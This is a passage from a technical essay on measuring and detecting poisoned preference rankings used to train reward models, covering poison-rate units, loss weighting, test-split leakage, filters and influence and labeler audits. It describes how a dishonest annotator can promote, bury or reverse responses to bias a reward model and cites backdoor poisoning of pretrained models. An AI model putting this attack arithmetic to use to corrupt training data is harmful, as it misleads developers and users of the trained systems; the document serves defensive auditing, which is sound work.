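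*ResponseRank* instead divides the loss by the number of comparisons in the batch, which gives every pair the same weight. The weight of a corrupted ranking therefore depends on how the developer averages the loss, as well as on the pairs themselves.

A developer could also average within each ranking and then multiply by the number of responses, K. A promotion affects 2/K of a ranking's weight, so it would have a weight of 2 whatever the length of the list. In this dataset, 100 promotions would have 0.31% of the total weight at either length. This weighting fits the earlier finding that a full ranking of K items is worth roughly K times as much data. But reversals would still affect more of the weight in long lists (1.38%, against 0.62% in short ones), and these figures are only arithmetic for a method that has not been tested.

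The Plackett–Luce loss treats a K-way ranking as K−1 choices, so its poison rate is a share of the dataset's 55,000 choices. A promotion makes one choice wrong, so 100 promotions corrupt 0.18% of the choices, whether the rankings are nine-way or four-way. A burial makes every choice in its ranking wrong, so 100 burials corrupt 1.45% of the choices if the rankings are nine-way and 0.55% if they are four-way. Lambert mentions that the early Starling models used this kind of loss.

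### Adding ordinary comparisons

Poison rates counted in different units diverge more when a dataset mixes rankings with single comparisons. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), for example, combines UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, with HelpSteer2, which has two.

Suppose a second dataset has 100,000 single comparisons and 1,000 nine-way rankings. That makes 101,000 labeling tasks and 136,000 pairs. An attacker corrupts 100 of the tasks, or about 0.1% of them.

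| What the attacker corrupts | Flipped pairs | Share of all pairs | Share of weight, averaged within each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 single comparisons | 100 | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| 100 rankings, by promotion | 800 | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| 100 rankings, by reversal | 3,600 | 2.65% | 0.10% |

With pooled pairs, reversing one ranking flips 36 times as many pairs as flipping one comparison. To flip 1% of the pairs, the attacker must flip 1,360 single comparisons or reverse 38 rankings.

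Averaging removes this advantage, but it also cuts the 1,000 rankings from 26% of the weight to 1%, so a careful ordering of nine responses counts no more than a single comparison. Most developers who paid for those rankings would want them to count for more.

Checking the rankings first is a precaution that takes less work. Having a second person repeat all 1,000 would add only 1% to the number of tasks and would cover 26% of the pairs. The hours would rise by more than 1%, since ranking nine responses takes longer.

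### The question each rate answers

The shares of labelers and rankings describe what the attacker had to do. Kusaka and colleagues measure the attacker's effort in flipped labels, and say that the most realistic attacker is arguably an annotator who can change only the labels. When that annotator submits rankings, flipping 36 labels can take no more effort than flipping one. The number of rankings is then the better measure of effort, and the number of labelers shows how many people the attacker had to recruit or accounts they had to take over.

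Privacy researchers have also had to choose a unit. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one unit of data barely affects the probability of any result. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) argues that the unit should be a person, because people usually contribute several records each.

*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with protecting labels one at a time. A common method flips each label with a fixed probability. At a privacy setting of ε = 1, protecting a single label means flipping it 27% of the time. By the paper's formula, protecting 36 labels together means flipping each one 49% of the time, which leaves almost no information. Zhang and colleagues instead average the gradients from each person's labels, remove outliers and add noise.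 Their guarantee covers any change to all of one person's labels, so it also limits a dishonest labeler's influence.

The share of flipped pairs measures how much of the training set is wrong. It's the right figure for comparing a ranking dataset with published attacks on pairs, but it's a poor guide to the effect on the reward model. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped randomly chosen labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and trained two reward models. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The targeted attack described earlier succeeded with 0.3%.

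Loss weight is closer to influence on training. Under the all-pairs loss, flipping a pair changes the gradient on the scores in proportion to the pair's weight, so the attacker's share of the weight measures their share of the direct effect on the scores. It doesn't measure whether those effects reinforce each other, which depends on whether the attacker keeps rewarding the same trait.

The share of prompts on which the target ends up first measures the attack's immediate effect on the data, but it should be calculated over the relevant prompts. If the 100 corrupted rankings all concern one topic with 200 prompts, the attacker has chosen the winner on half of that topic's prompts, even though the dataset-wide rate is only 1%. The rate can also fall to zero if the developer has three rankings per prompt and merges them by majority vote. Only testing the trained reward model can show whether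 it prefers similar responses on new prompts.

Any percentage can also mislead if the attack depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models with anywhere from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. These models were pretrained on ordinary text, and reward models may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to report counts alongside rates.

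### What a report should state

A paper or audit that gives a poison rate for ranking data should state

- the number of corrupted rankings and the total, along with how many labelers submitted them
- how many rankings there are of each length, both in the whole dataset and among the corrupted ones
- the Kendall distance of each corrupted ranking from the honest one, or at least the distribution of distances
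- the breaking scheme, meaning which pairs the training code takes from a ranking
- the weighting, including what the code divides by when it averages and how it treats ties

For the first dataset, a report might read: "One of 40 labelers corrupted 100 of 10,000 rankings. The dataset has 5,000 rankings of four responses and 5,000 of nine, and all the corrupted rankings have nine. Each corrupted ranking has a Kendall distance of 8 from the original. We train on all pairs and average the loss within each ranking." A reader can work out that the attacker flipped 800 pairs, or 0.38% of the total. If the report adds that every corrupted ranking moved the worst response to first place, the reader also knows where the target ended up.

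That addition matters because a distance of 8 could be a burial, which does more damage under the Plackett–Luce loss than a promotion does. It could also be eight swaps scattered through the list, which might not benefit anyone.

Researchers who plant the corruption themselves can report all of this exactly. A developer who suspects a real attack can only estimate the distances by having other people rank the same responses, and those estimates will also reflect ordinary disagreement between the people ranking.

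The report should also say whether the rate applies before or after filtering. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from which the researchers and their vendor eventually excluded about half of all annotations. If a filter like that removed half of the honest rankings but none of the attacker's, a 1% rate would become almost 2%.

### Keeping a ranking's pairs together

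Code that treats each pair as a separate record can break up a ranking long before training starts. This causes problems when the developer sets aside test data, filters out bad labels, or looks for influential records.

#### Test data

If the developer set aside a random 10% of the pairs as a test set, about 98% of the nine-way rankings and 47% of the four-way rankings would have pairs in both the training and test sets. For nine-way rankings, at least 73% of the test pairs could also be inferred by combining two training pairs.

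With corrupted rankings, the problem is worse than an inflated score because the test pairs contain the same corruption as the training pairs. A reward model that memorizes the attacker's ranking therefore scores higher on the test.

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, reports how large such an error can be. Kirin trained a small classifier on a language model's internal states to predict which of two replies a person preferred. In the first version of the paper, Kirin turned each pair into two mirror-image rows and split the data by row, so the classifier was tested on mirror images of its training data. It scored 84.5%, but 61.5% after Kirin split the data by pair, though the two versions may also have shortened long conversations differently. A second classifier had the same kind of leak but scored 21.75%, far below chance, so a leak doesn't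 always make the results look good.

Kirin's remedy is to split the data by the unit that generates the rows, then check that no unit appears on both sides of the split. For ranking data, that unit is the whole ranking, or the prompt if several people ranked the same responses.

Some recent projects already split by prompt. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) groups pairs by the user's last message and assigns each whole group to one side of the split, which gives 95,017 training pairs in 80,869 groups. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* removes every pair from its final test set whose prompt appears elsewhere in the data. This removed about 9% of the pairs, reducing the set from 24,806 to 22,561. The paper also reports the number of prompts, 12,554, which better indicates how much independent evidence the test contains.

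Splitting the data by prompt still leaves the same labelers in both the training and test sets. If an attacker always promotes flattering responses, the reward model can learn this preference from the training rankings and be marked correct for it on the test rankings. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) found that models can learn the quirks of individual annotators, and recommends that different people label the training and test data.

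Ouyang and colleagues did a version of both. They split InstructGPT's data by the customer who submitted each prompt and limited each customer to 200 prompts. In the five-group experiment described earlier, the reward models predicted the preferences of labelers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, about three points higher than for the group left out.

One split by labeler isn't enough if only one labeler is corrupt. If the developer of the first dataset sets aside four of the 40 labelers, there is a 10% chance that the dishonest one is among them. The training data would then be clean, and 10% of the test rankings would be corrupt. Setting aside each group in turn, as OpenAI did, lets the developer see whether one group's results differ from the others.

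#### Filters

A filter that checks pairs one at a time can turn a ranking into a set of pairs that no labeler could have submitted. If the attacker submits D > A > B > C and the filter corrects only "D beats C", the data contain a loop: D beats A, A beats C, and C beats D. The filter catches one corrupted pair but leaves D with undeserved wins over A and B.

Deleting the whole ranking avoids this but wastes good data. In a nine-way ranking with one promotion, 28 of the 36 pairs are correct. If the developer can tell which response moved, they can delete only the eight pairs that involve it, which are the wrong ones.

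#### Influence audits

Some audits estimate how much each record affects the trained model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the reward model's error on a trusted set of comparisons would change if one training pair had slightly more weight. Min, Lee and colleagues used this method to look for biased labels in Anthropic's data. People checked 100 of the flagged pairs and judged 47 to be mislabeled.

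The auditor should add up the estimates for all the pairs in a ranking, because removing one wrong pair out of eight leaves seven that still train the reward model toward the same error. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that the estimated effect of removing a group of records correlates well with the real effect on many datasets, though the estimates can be far off. The sums are therefore useful for deciding which rankings to check first, but not for measuring the damage.

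A promotion is easier to find if the auditor also adds up the estimates by response. Suppose flipping a pair raises its estimate by 1, and each estimate has an independent random error of about 1. A promotion then adds 8 to the total for a nine-way ranking, which is easy to miss because that total has a random error of about 6. It also adds 8 to the total for the eight pairs that involve the promoted response, where the random error is only about 2.8.

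*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) audits each preference by comparing it with the 15 records that have the most similar prompts. The method shows a language model one of these records as an example and measures whether the recorded preference becomes more or less likely. Large shifts suggest a labeling error. On HH-RLHF, the records it flagged were 2.2 times as likely as randomly chosen ones to contain confirmed errors.

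If a developer applied this method unchanged to pairs from nine-way rankings, each pair would have 35 others with the same prompt, enough to fill all 15 places. The audit would then compare the attacker's pairs mostly with one another, and pairs from one ranking never contradict each other.

The method could also fail to protect rare prompts. It spares a record from deletion if the record appears in few others' neighbor lists, but pairs from the same ranking would all appear in one another's lists, so even a unique prompt would look common. Taking neighbors only from other rankings would fix both problems.

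#### Audits of labelers

Developers can group records by labeler as well as by ranking, which lets them trace an unreliable labeler's other rankings. The HelpSteer2 project, which had about 1,000 annotators, removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others or whom its vendor considered untrustworthy. These checks and clearer guidelines raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also collected three to five judgments per sample, but the exclusion rule it describes drops samples whose three closest judgments were too far apart, which doesn't lead a developer to a labeler's other rankings.

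An audit of labelers has to allow for honest inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared how individual annotators scored pairs of similar prompts. In one dataset, PRISM, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that a person's judgments may also shift with their condition while working. A developer should therefore record the time of each ranking as well as the labeler's identity, since a tired labeler and a dishonest one could otherwise be hard to tell apart.
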